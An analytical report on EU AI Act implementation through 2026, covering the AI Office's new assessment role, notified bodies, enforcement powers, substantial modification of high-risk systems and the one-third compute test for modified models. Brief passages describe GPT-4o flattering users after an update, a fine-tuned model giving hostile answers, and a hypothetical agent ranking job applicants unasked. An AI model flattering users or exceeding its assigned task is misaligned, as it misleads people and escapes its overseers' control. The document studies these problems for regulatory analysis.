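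The gap matters more as companies rely on their unreleased models. Huxiu points out that California's and Illinois's frontier AI laws also tie their main disclosure duties to deployment, but cover earlier stages indirectly, through assessments of the risks of internal use and yearly outside audits. In the EU, a company that uses its strongest model only internally may not have to notify the model or send a Model Report, which is otherwise due by the release date.

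## July 2026: the AI Office becomes responsible for some reviews before release

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the requirements for high-risk systems that a company might build on its own frontier model. It also put the AI Office in charge of the few such systems that need an outside assessment before release. The amendment hardly changed what the company must do before it releases the model itself.

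Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the Official Journal version of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the requirements for Annex III systems would have begun to apply. Those requirements now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The requirements for AI in Annex I products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

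### Why lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules

According to the recitals, lawmakers postponed the date because standards and guidance were late and national authorities and assessment frameworks were slow to be set up. They concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much and might have prevented the rules from being applied effectively.

This argument is strongest for biometrics. In August 2026 a company with a new emotion recognition system would have needed a notified body, because the Commission had not cited any AI standards. But member states do not appear to have designated any under the Act by then, so the rules would have worked as a temporary ban on new products of this kind.

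The argument is weaker for the other seven areas in Annex III, where providers assess themselves with or without standards. A recruitment software company could have tested its product for bias, written the documentation and arranged human oversight by August 2026. It would have had to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy meant, and might have had to repeat some of the work when the standards appeared. That would have been a burden for a small firm, but it could still have sold its product. Lawmakers could have postponed only the rules for systems that need an outside assessor, but they gave all eight areas the same new date.

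The delay harms the people these systems judge. A rejected job applicant has to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. The wait may be much longer if the employer uses software that was already on the market, because the Act exempts such software until its design changes significantly. The delay also gives companies more time to get products on the market early enough to be exempt.

Others objected to the slow preparation that had made a delay necessary. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Dutch data protection authority urged its government to speed up and said it was worried about the lack of progress on supervision and standards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article as saying that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act, which had gone from a blueprint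 to a cautionary tale.

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, complained that a postponement of one year was too short. It said legislators had left almost two years "largely unused" when they could have been setting up national procedures for designating AI assessors.

The new dates are fixed, so they will not automatically move again if standards are late. The recitals say the Commission should have standards and other support ready "in due time", but they set no deadline and no consequence if the Commission is late.

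### Which systems the AI Office's new duty reaches

Before the amendment, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if its provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Article 75(1) now makes the Office the only supervisor of such systems, including when another company in the same group developed the model. The article also covers AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one that the Commission has designated and that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission already supervises general-purpose models and these platforms, so a single office can now examine the model and the product together.

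Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office will be responsible for these providers' conformity assessments, with some exceptions. Most systems fall under the exceptions, because Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible only if it already supervises the system, the system is high-risk, and Article 43 requires an outside assessment. The table shows how these conditions apply to systems that a company builds on its own model.

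| System | Does the AI Office supervise it? | Does it need an outside assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition from callers' voices | Yes | Yes, unless the provider qualifies for internal control |
| Ranking of job applicants | Yes | No |
| Exam scoring | Yes | No |
| Control of a power grid | No, critical infrastructure is an exception | No |
| Credit scoring by a bank that trained its own model | No, financial institutions are an exception | No |
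| Legal research for judges | No, the administration of justice is an exception | No |
| Tumour detection in a medical device | No, Annex I products are an exception | Usually |

Only the emotion recognition system meets all the conditions. For systems built on a company's own model, the duty therefore covers only biometrics under the current law. The recitals confirm that outside assessment of Annex III systems "currently concerns only" biometrics.

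That small group will shrink further if new standards let biometrics providers choose internal control, but it will grow if the Commission requires outside assessment in other areas, such as employment. If employment were added, the AI Office would become responsible for assessing recruitment tools that model developers build on their own models.

The rule for very large platforms covers slightly more systems because it contains none of these exceptions. Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. If OpenAI added a diagnostic feature to ChatGPT that counted as a medical device and needed a notified body, the rule on own-model systems would exclude the feature as an Annex I product, but the rule on platforms would include it. Since the two rules are alternatives, the better reading is that the AI Office would be responsible. If OpenAI sold the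 same feature as a separate app, national authorities would remain responsible.

The drafting leaves a gap for police systems. The exceptions cover systems "provided by" police and border authorities, but only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". That paragraph concerns financial institutions, so read literally, the exception does not cover police systems.

Articles 43 and 75(1e) conflict over who is responsible for reviewing face recognition that a model developer sells to the police. Under Article 43, the national market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, but Article 75(1e) gives responsibility to the AI Office, which must pass the work to a designated notified body. The recitals say that national authorities should keep their role where specific sectoral supervision exists, which favours the national authority, but the articles do not settle the conflict.

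The duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act's chapter on market surveillance took effect. It has no practical effect yet, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for biometrics and from 2 August 2028 for a medical feature inside a large platform.

### An assessor that the provider does not choose

A hypothetical company has trained its own language model and wants to sell call centres a tool that detects anger in callers' voices but not in staff voices. The company plans to release the tool in January 2028, before it can rely on a full set of standards.

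Normally a provider picks a notified body and applies to it. This company has to apply to the Commission instead, which entrusts the assessment to a notified body that acts on its behalf. The company pays the notified body directly. If the notified body does the job badly, the Commission can immediately withdraw the work from it.

This partly answers the objection that notified bodies depend on the companies that choose them. An assessor that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission instead. The assessor's examination may be no deeper, though, because it follows the same Annex VII procedure.

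The new rule does not cover a start-up that builds an identical tool on the company's model, because the start-up did not develop the model and does not belong to the company's group. The start-up can choose its own notified body, and national authorities will supervise it. Two tools with the same model and purpose can therefore have different reviewers and supervisors.

### Who answers for a mistake

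Responsibility for a high-risk system passes from one participant to the next, and each checks something different. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, contains the rules for everyone in the table except the internal risk owners, whose role comes from the Code of Practice.

| Who | What they check | When | What can follow from a mistake |
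|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Before release and for as long as the system is in use | Orders to fix or withdraw the system; a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Internal risk owners | Systemic risks from the company's models | During development and after release | The company answers for it; the Code sets no personal penalties |
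| Notified body | The quality management system and the technical documentation | Before release, then in periodic audits | Loss of its designation; a fine; claims for damages under national law |
| Notifying authority | Whether the notified body is competent and independent | Before designation, then continuously | The Commission can investigate the notified body and, if the member state does not act, suspend or withdraw its designation |
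| AI Office | Own-model and platform systems, including the outside assessments it arranges | Before and after release | The provider can challenge its decisions in the EU courts |
| National market surveillance authority | All other high-risk systems | Mostly after release | The Commission can overrule it |

The provider remains responsible even if it has a certificate, and can't defend itself by pointing out that an expert missed the fault too.

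The Code of Practice requires signatories that have models with systemic risk to decide who in the company is responsible for that risk. The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) distinguishes risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under the Code, a board committee or independent body oversees the risks, while executives such as the head of research own the risks their work creates. A senior manager who does not run the core business supports and monitors those executives, and someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the arrangements work.

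The analysis focuses on this division of roles because that is where companies most need clarification. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. It also covers the Code's requirement for adequate resources, which include staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a risk owner who has to compete with the product team for chips may not be able to run the tests that would stop a release.

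These roles concern the model's systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks, so the four people in them might not check whether the call-centre tool mistakes a speech impairment for anger. That check is part of the tool's own risk management under Article 9.

If a member state withdraws a notified body's designation, the notifying authority has to identify the certificates that the body should not have granted and have them suspended or withdrawn. The others can remain valid for a limited period, for instance while another notified body takes over.

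The AI Office's new role makes it harder to tell who is liable for a bad assessment. National law normally decides whether people harmed by a product can claim compensation from the notified body, as the breast implant cases showed. But a notified body that assesses the call-centre tool acts on behalf of the Commission, and the EU treaties make the Union liable for damage that its institutions cause in their work. A victim could try to sue the Union, the notified body or both, but the amendment does not specify who would be liable.

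The AI Office could also be slower than a national authority to admit a mistake in the original assessment. If it investigated the start-up's tool after release, it would be questioning a certificate that it had arranged itself, whereas a national authority has no stake in the assessment. But the AI Office will have easier access to the assessment file, and it can stop using a notified body whose work proves poor.

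### Acting against a system that passed its assessment

Articles 79 to 82 set out how an authority can act despite a certificate or a presumption of conformity. Suppose people with speech impairments in Spain complain that the start-up's tool labels them as angry and that call centres then hang up on them.

Under Article 79, the Spanish market surveillance authority must evaluate the tool if it has sufficient reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also involve the national bodies that protect those rights. If the tool breaches the Act, the authority orders the start-up to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and informs the notified body. The start-up may be unable to retrain and retest a model in three weeks, so it may have to take the tool off the market first.

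If the start-up does too little, Spain can restrict or ban the tool on its own market, and must then notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take suitable action too.

Under Article 81, if another country objects, or the Commission thinks the Spanish measure breaches EU law, the Commission consults both sides and decides within six months of Spain's notification. If it supports Spain, every member state has to restrict the tool; otherwise, Spain must lift its ban. Spain also has to say whether a defective standard caused the problem, because the Commission may then need to restrict or withdraw that standard's citation. Otherwise, other companies could keep building the same fault into their products and still enjoy a presumption of conformity.

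Article 82 also covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Unlike the Latvian authorities in the lawnmower case, the Spanish authority would not need to prove a breach. It could order the start-up to remove the risk even if the start-up had met every requirement. The Commission then decides whether the order is justified. This limits what an assessment before release can settle, although an authority would need good evidence to persuade the Commission that full compliance was not enough.

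Article 80 covers systems that never had a conformity assessment because the provider decided they were not high-risk. If the authority disagrees, it can make the provider meet all the high-risk requirements. It can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them.

The AI Office uses the same basic powers for the systems it supervises, and Articles 75a to 75d add rules of its own:

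- It can ask for information by simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or by a binding decision. It can fine a company for misleading answers to either.
- It can order access to a system and inspect it remotely. It can also enter and seal business premises, but only in the EU, so an American developer's main laboratories are out of reach.
- It can accept a company's promises, make them legally binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them.
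- Before it finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings. It must publish the final decision.
- It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the maximum would be €5 million a day.

National authorities cannot take over if they think the AI Office is too passive. If the Spanish authority suspected a problem with the model developer's tool, it could send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it will act, and would not have to finish an investigation in that time. Many callers could use the tool in the meantime. This delay is a clear disadvantage compared with having an authority that can open its own case the same day.

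### Assessors and officials in December 2026

According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Act's section on notified bodies has applied since August 2025, but no member state appears to have announced a designation by early December 2026. Two companies have announced accreditations, a step towards designation. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council.

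A member state still has to designate DEKRA and notify the Commission and the other member states before the company can carry out these assessments, so DEKRA overstates its position when it describes itself as "authorized". Its accreditation is evidence of competence. It also shortens the period for objections after notification from two months to two weeks.

Team-NB expected that designation procedures might begin only in early 2027, because EU and national implementing rules had to come first. That would leave assessors of medical AI about 18 months to obtain their designations and examine every product before August 2028. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for medical devices. Its members have an interest in a simpler designation procedure because they would have to go through it, but their warning is plausible given how few assessors have even been accredited.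 If the same timetable applied to biometrics, providers would have less than a year before December 2027.

The 18-month interim power for existing notified bodies eases the shortage for products such as medical devices, but does not cover biometric systems. The amendment also lets these bodies submit a single application for designation under the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for it, and makes one AI Act designation valid for all the Section A laws under which they work. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur expected the authorities that already designate assessors for each product to take on the AI work.

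One of the new Annex XIV codes for notified bodies' competence covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models. The call-centre tool would therefore need an assessor with both this code and the one for emotion recognition. The AI Office will have to find a body with the generative AI code for every system that reaches it through the own-model rule, and very few bodies may qualify.

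Another code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This wording is confusing because most current agents run on general-purpose models and so are already covered by a different code. A careful notified body would apply for both codes. The codes describe an assessor's competence and do not create a duty to have an agent assessed.

National supervision is also incomplete. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report. Some of the others may have had working authorities but not yet notified the Commission. But a compliance guide by the software vendor GLACIS, updated in April, describes Germany's implementing law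 as a draft, the Dutch one as out for consultation and Poland's new authority as still being set up. Member states were still discussing market surveillance and assessment before release when the AI Board met in September, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The New York Times counted about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit in September. GLACIS puts the whole office at more than 125 people, with a target of around 140, but its figures come from a vendor's guide and are weak evidence.

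AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, treats 36 officials as the entire staff for enforcing the Act across the EU. That is misleading, because national authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. Its prediction that enforcement will depend mainly on complaints is more convincing. 高 reports that the AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on general-purpose models, and for whistleblowers.

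The new assessment duty should not require many technical staff at first, because notified bodies will do the testing and providers will pay them. But the AI Office needs people who can judge whether a notified body did the work properly, and since August it has also had to handle information requests to model providers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups and several researchers asked EU leaders in November to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. The amendment provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so staff numbers depend on the EU's budget negotiations.

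## 2021 to 2026: what happens when an assessed system or model changes

A conformity assessment describes a system at one moment, but companies often update AI products within weeks of release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. It improved at some other tasks.

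Those models are long obsolete, and part of the decline was not a loss of ability. For example, the June version put formatting marks around its code, so a program expecting bare code could not run it. But a company that had built such a program would still have had a broken product.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in standard tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery.

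Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples that contained hidden security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of the selected questions, which were unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

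### What counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, quotes the definition in Article 3(23), which has three parts:

- Someone changes the system after its release.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
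- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Under Article 43(4), in the European Commission's online text, the provider needs a new assessment even if only the current customer will use the modified system. The procedure is the same as for a new product, so most providers assess their own systems again. They may not have to repeat every test. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, which says that a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification does not affect.

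The word "affects" is difficult to interpret, but a sensible reading is that a change matters if the old evidence no longer shows that the system complies. If any movement in accuracy counted, a provider would need a new assessment after almost every unplanned retraining, including one that reduced bias. The rule would achieve little if it covered only changes that made a system non-compliant, because a provider may not sell such a system anyway. Recital 128 supports a fairly low threshold, since it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

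Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation. Software that engineers retrain once a year may not qualify for this rule, but it does not need to, because the definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

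Article 96 requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission was still preparing them in June 2026, according to CERRE, and does not appear to have published them by early December. The conformity assessment guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a section on the subject.

CERRE recommends that the Commission's guidelines list examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. The examples could cover changes to the model, the tools and data connected to it, its safeguards, and human oversight arrangements. The Commission has already drafted guidance of this type for the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification in a similar way. One question under that draft is whether a software update creates risks that the manufacturer did not anticipate, such as a new way to attack the product.

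CERRE also warns that a broad definition could discourage companies from improving their systems. This is a reasonable concern, but the companies that supported CERRE's series of papers include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition.

### Four changes to recruitment software

Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and a retailer uses it. The vendor's initial assessment includes a plan to retrain the software every year on the latest twelve months of applications. Under the plan, accuracy must stay above 85%, and the accuracy gap between men and women must not exceed 3 percentage points.

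After the first planned retraining, accuracy is 88% and the gap is 2 points, so the vendor can release the new version without another assessment. A year later, another retrained version has a gap of 5 points. The plan does not cover this version, and releasing it would require a new assessment because a gap that large affects compliance with the rules on bias. The vendor can instead keep the old version or train the new one again.

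The vendor set the 3-point limit itself and could have chosen 8. CERRE describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. A broad plan demands more of the vendor, though, since it must be able to show that the software would meet the requirements anywhere within the limits.

Unplanned changes can also add up. If each of ten updates widens the gap by half a point, none looks important compared with the previous version, but together they widen it by 5 points. The definition refers to the initial assessment, so the vendor should compare each update with the version it originally assessed. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check for such accumulation, but notes that it would add to companies' costs.

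**Replacing the language model.** The vendor replaces the language model in its software with a newer one, and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly. A plan that says only that the vendor "may upgrade the model" should not be enough, because the vendor could not have assessed a model that did not yet exist. The vendor would have a better argument if the plan had fixed the tests and pass marks for any replacement.

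The same thing can happen when the model's developer updates the model behind an online service, even if the vendor does nothing. The definition is not limited to changes the provider makes, and the model is a component of the vendor's system. The vendor could therefore need a new assessment because of an update it did not know about. A careful vendor would use its written agreement with the developer, which Article 25(4) requires, to secure advance notice of updates or continued access to a fixed version.

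The retailer starts using the software to decide which employees to promote, and gives it their performance reviews and attendance records. Annex III lists promotion as a separate use, and the vendor never tested the software on this kind of data. CERRE thinks a change like this is likely to be a substantial modification.

CERRE finds the answer less clear if the retailer uses the software for outside applicants to all its jobs, including managers. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose to include the "specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's documentation. Using the software to select managers modifies that purpose if the vendor's instructions limit the software to entry-level jobs, but probably does not if they refer only to "retail jobs".

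The retailer might also lower the cut-off score for the shortlist. This can change who gets an interview even if nobody has changed the code or the training data. A vendor that provides the setting should assess the whole range of values it allows.

An AI system's accuracy can decline without any change to its software. If applicants begin to write their CVs with chatbots, for example, recruitment software might become less able to tell strong candidates from weak ones, and its accuracy might fall from 88% to 75%. *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (Vela et al., 2022) reported this kind of decline in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset tested.

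The software has deteriorated, but nobody has changed it, so the vendor does not need a new assessment. The vendor must still correct the fault or withdraw the software, because the accuracy requirement applies throughout the system's life. If the repair involves a new model or new kinds of data that the plan did not mention, it could be a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

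CERRE gives a hospital example in which one company's update harms another company's product. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first provider retrains its system and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives a different pattern of risk scores from the one its provider tested it on, and may miss patients who are deteriorating. The retraining was planned and nobody changed the alarm system, so neither provider has clearly made a substantial modification.

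### Who decides whether a change matters

Under internal control, the provider decides by itself whether a change is substantial. An authority can disagree later, but only if it learns of the change.

Under Annex VII, a provider with a certificate from a notified body must tell that body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. For example, the provider of a certified emotion recognition system could not replace the model and decide on its own that the change was unimportant.

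This control could end at the next substantial modification. If the Commission has cited the necessary standards by then and the provider has followed them in full, the provider may choose internal control for the new assessment.

For products such as medical devices, the 2026 amendment to Article 43(3) applies only selected parts of Annex VII. These include the rules on changes to the quality management system but not the rule on approving changes to the AI system itself, so manufacturers must look to their product law for that approval. For medical devices, CERRE points to official guidance, written for older devices in a transitional period, that includes a flowchart and examples of significant software changes.

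A provider may want to try an update on some of its users before deciding whether to release it to everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. CERRE notes that, for a high-risk system, such a trial could count either as research on a new version or as the release of a modified system. The Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but Article 60 permits such tests of high-risk systems before release if the provider registers a test plan, obtains the participants' informed consent and accepts official oversight. The Act has no equivalent procedure for general-purpose models.

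### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or turns another AI system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. The retailer that uses the recruitment software for promotions therefore replaces the vendor as the provider of the modified version. The retailer then needs a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

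The retailer would struggle to assess software it did not write. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council therefore specified that the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. Authorities can fine an original provider that does not cooperate.

The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exception suits the supplier of a general chatbot better than a vendor whose software is already high-risk. According to CERRE, the chatbot supplier may still have to cooperate, because the separate duty to make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system has no such exception. CERRE also finds no direct duty for the retailer to tell the vendor about its modification.

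General chatbots are a harder case because they have no initial conformity assessment against which to judge a change. A company that connects one to a tool for ranking CVs clearly gives it a high-risk purpose. CERRE is less certain about a company that gives all its staff a chatbot if the human resources department then uses it to summarise and compare CVs. If every such use counted, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk AI. An instruction from management to use the chatbot to compare applicants would be much stronger evidence of a new purpose than an employee occasionally using it to summarise a CV.

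AI agents make it harder to identify who changed the purpose. If a manager asks a general-purpose agent to fill a vacancy and it ranks the applicants without being told to, neither the supplier nor the employer has chosen that use. CERRE argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to this situation and asks for guidance on who should be responsible.

### Monitoring after release

The Act relies on monitoring to detect problems such as drift. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data, including information from customers, on how the system performs throughout its life. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. In the hospital example, the alarm system's provider should therefore watch for changes in the risk scores the system receives, but it can do this properly only if the hospital or the other provider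 shares the data.

The plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was to adopt a mandatory template for the plan by February 2026. In the amendment, the European Parliament and Council instead required the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months before the rules apply to them.

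Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally to the national market surveillance authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must generally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the Office instead, which passes the information to the national authority.

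The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This matters for software that a company updates every night, because the next update may replace the version that caused the harm.

A gradual fall in accuracy is not itself a serious incident. If the recruitment software starts rejecting good candidates at random, the vendor should discover this through monitoring but may not have to report it. If the software rejects women because of their sex, the vendor must report a breach of equality law once it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the discrimination.

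### Older designs and the incentive to leave them alone

The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only after its design changes significantly. Article 111(2) says "significant changes in their designs" instead of "substantial modification", but recital 177 treats the two as equivalent in substance.

The definition of a substantial modification is hard to apply to older systems. It covers changes that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment, and an older system never had one. A vendor that released its recruitment software in November 2027 therefore has no approved or documented list of planned changes to rely on. It could argue that yearly retraining on the same kind of data leaves the design unchanged, but that claim would be much harder to defend if it replaced the underlying language model.

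According to recital 39 of the amendment, published on EUR-Lex, a significant design change triggers all the relevant duties, including the conformity assessment. This gives the vendor a reason to avoid improvements. If it discovers in 2029 that its software ranks older applicants unfairly, redesigning the software would mean complying with all the high-risk rules. The software would stay exempt if left unchanged, although the vendor's customers could still face claims under equality law.

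### Is a changed system still the same system?

Ferrario approaches these problems through the philosophy of identity. On this account, a system remains the same over time if its function, its "trustworthiness profile" and its "trustworthiness level" all stay the same. The profile is the set of commitments the system must meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. The level measures how well the system meets them.

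Ferrario thinks the Act already handles change over time in a broadly similar way, because it compares a modified system with the purpose and requirements in the initial assessment. But the Act specifies only what makes a system new, while the philosophical account also specifies what keeps it the same. The two give different results for some changes to the recruitment software.

| Change | Under the Act | On Ferrario's criteria |
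|---|---|---|
| Retraining within the planned limits | Same system | Same system, if its commitments allowed for the change |
| A new model that changes accuracy significantly | New system, unless the provider planned the change | New system, unless its commitments allowed for the change |
| Use for promotions | New system | New system, because its function has changed |
| Accuracy falls but nobody changes the software | Same system | New system, because its level has fallen |

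The last row shows a weakness in the Act, since a large fall in accuracy can make the original evidence worthless without triggering a new assessment. But treating the software as a new system would not help much, because the vendor needs to repair it and the Act already requires that.

The proposed criteria would also need some tolerance, because accuracy measurements nearly always vary a little. If several commitments were combined into one level, a gain in accuracy for younger applicants could conceal a loss for older ones.

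Ferrario mainly criticizes the Act for having no test for deciding whether two coexisting copies or versions of a stand-alone high-risk system, such as recruitment software, count as the same. In one of the paper's examples, a vendor offers airports two equally accurate face recognition systems, but one is faster and costs more. The authorities consider them equivalent and refuse to pay extra for the faster one. The dispute is mainly about price, and the authorities could settle it by specifying the speed they need.

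In another example, a company sells twelve healthcare institutions software that prioritises emergency patients, and engineers at one hospital modify their copy. If that copy harms patients, the company and the authorities must decide whether the other eleven copies could have the same fault. To investigate this, they need reliable records of how the copies differ, but not a general theory of when two copies count as the same system.

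For older designs, the Act needs a test of whether two systems are the same model. Recital 39 extends the exemption to other units of the same "type and model", so a vendor could sell customised versions under one name for years and claim that they are all the same model. The July 2026 amendment made the exemption depend on whether systems are the same model but did not supply a test.

### The one-third test for modified models

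General-purpose models do not undergo a conformity assessment, so the rules on substantial modification do not apply to them. The Act also does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission addressed this in its July 2025 guidelines, which are not legally binding but which it intends to follow when it enforces the Act.

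According to CERRE, whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model under the guidelines if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical test is whether the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original.

The illustrative company's model, with 200 billion parameters, takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and one third of that is 6 × 10^24. At six operations per parameter for each token, a customer that retrains all the parameters reaches the threshold after *D* tokens:

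*D* = (6 × 10^24) / (6 × 2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^12

The customer would need more than 5 trillion tokens. If it cannot find out or estimate the original computation, the guidelines instead use one third of the threshold for systemic risk. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 2.8 trillion tokens for this model.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute. If a customer trains this model on 6,000 examples, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and each example contains 500 tokens, the training uses 3 million tokens and 3.6 × 10^18 operations. The one-third threshold is about 1.7 million times higher. Yet the GPT-4o experiment showed that so little training can make a model hostile.

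The test is practical because a small company can calculate in advance whether it will become a model provider, and it does not become one every time it adapts a chatbot to its own vocabulary. But the test measures the size of a modification, which is a poor guide to its effects. A company that fine-tunes a model in a harmful way will usually have no duties as a model provider, although it will have the duties of a system provider if it builds a high-risk product.

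### When a frontier model's report needs an update

When the original developer updates a model, the one-third test is irrelevant because the developer is already the provider. An early draft of the guidelines required separate documentation for a new model but only an update to the existing documents for a new version, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final guidelines treat later versions from the same large training run as one model.

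The Code of Practice has a more detailed rule for signatories with the most advanced models. They must update the Model Report, their risk assessment for the AI Office, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. The Code gives these examples:

- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance because of further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
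- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different kinds of systems.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.
- A condition that the company itself had identified as undermining its case has occurred.

If the company makes the change deliberately, it must reassess the risks and finish the new report before it releases the update. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose abilities have not changed. The AI Office receives the new report within five business days, but the company does not need the office's approval to release the update.

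Many changes in behaviour fall outside both rules. An update could make a model worse at arithmetic or change the format of its code without increasing any systemic risk. Flattery is harder to classify, because harmful manipulation is one of the risks that signatories must assess. But a company could conclude that a model which agrees too readily with individual users does not threaten society on the scale the Code covers. It would then release the update without a new report, as long as the model's other risks had not changed materially.

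A customer's light fine-tuning can also go unassessed, because it does not make the customer a model provider and the original developer may never see the customer's version. Instructions that a company adds to a chatbot can change its answers considerably, but they use no training computation. If the product is not high-risk, the company does not need a conformity assessment before or after such a change.

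### Planned changes in medical devices and cars

US law lets a public authority, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approve planned changes to medical devices in advance. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply for permission to sell a device. In its December 2024 guidance for AI devices, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

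The EU recruitment software vendor can also plan its changes, but no outsider has to review the plan. An FDA reviewer could ask why a plan allows an accuracy gap of up to 8 points instead of 3, and refuse to authorise it without a good answer.

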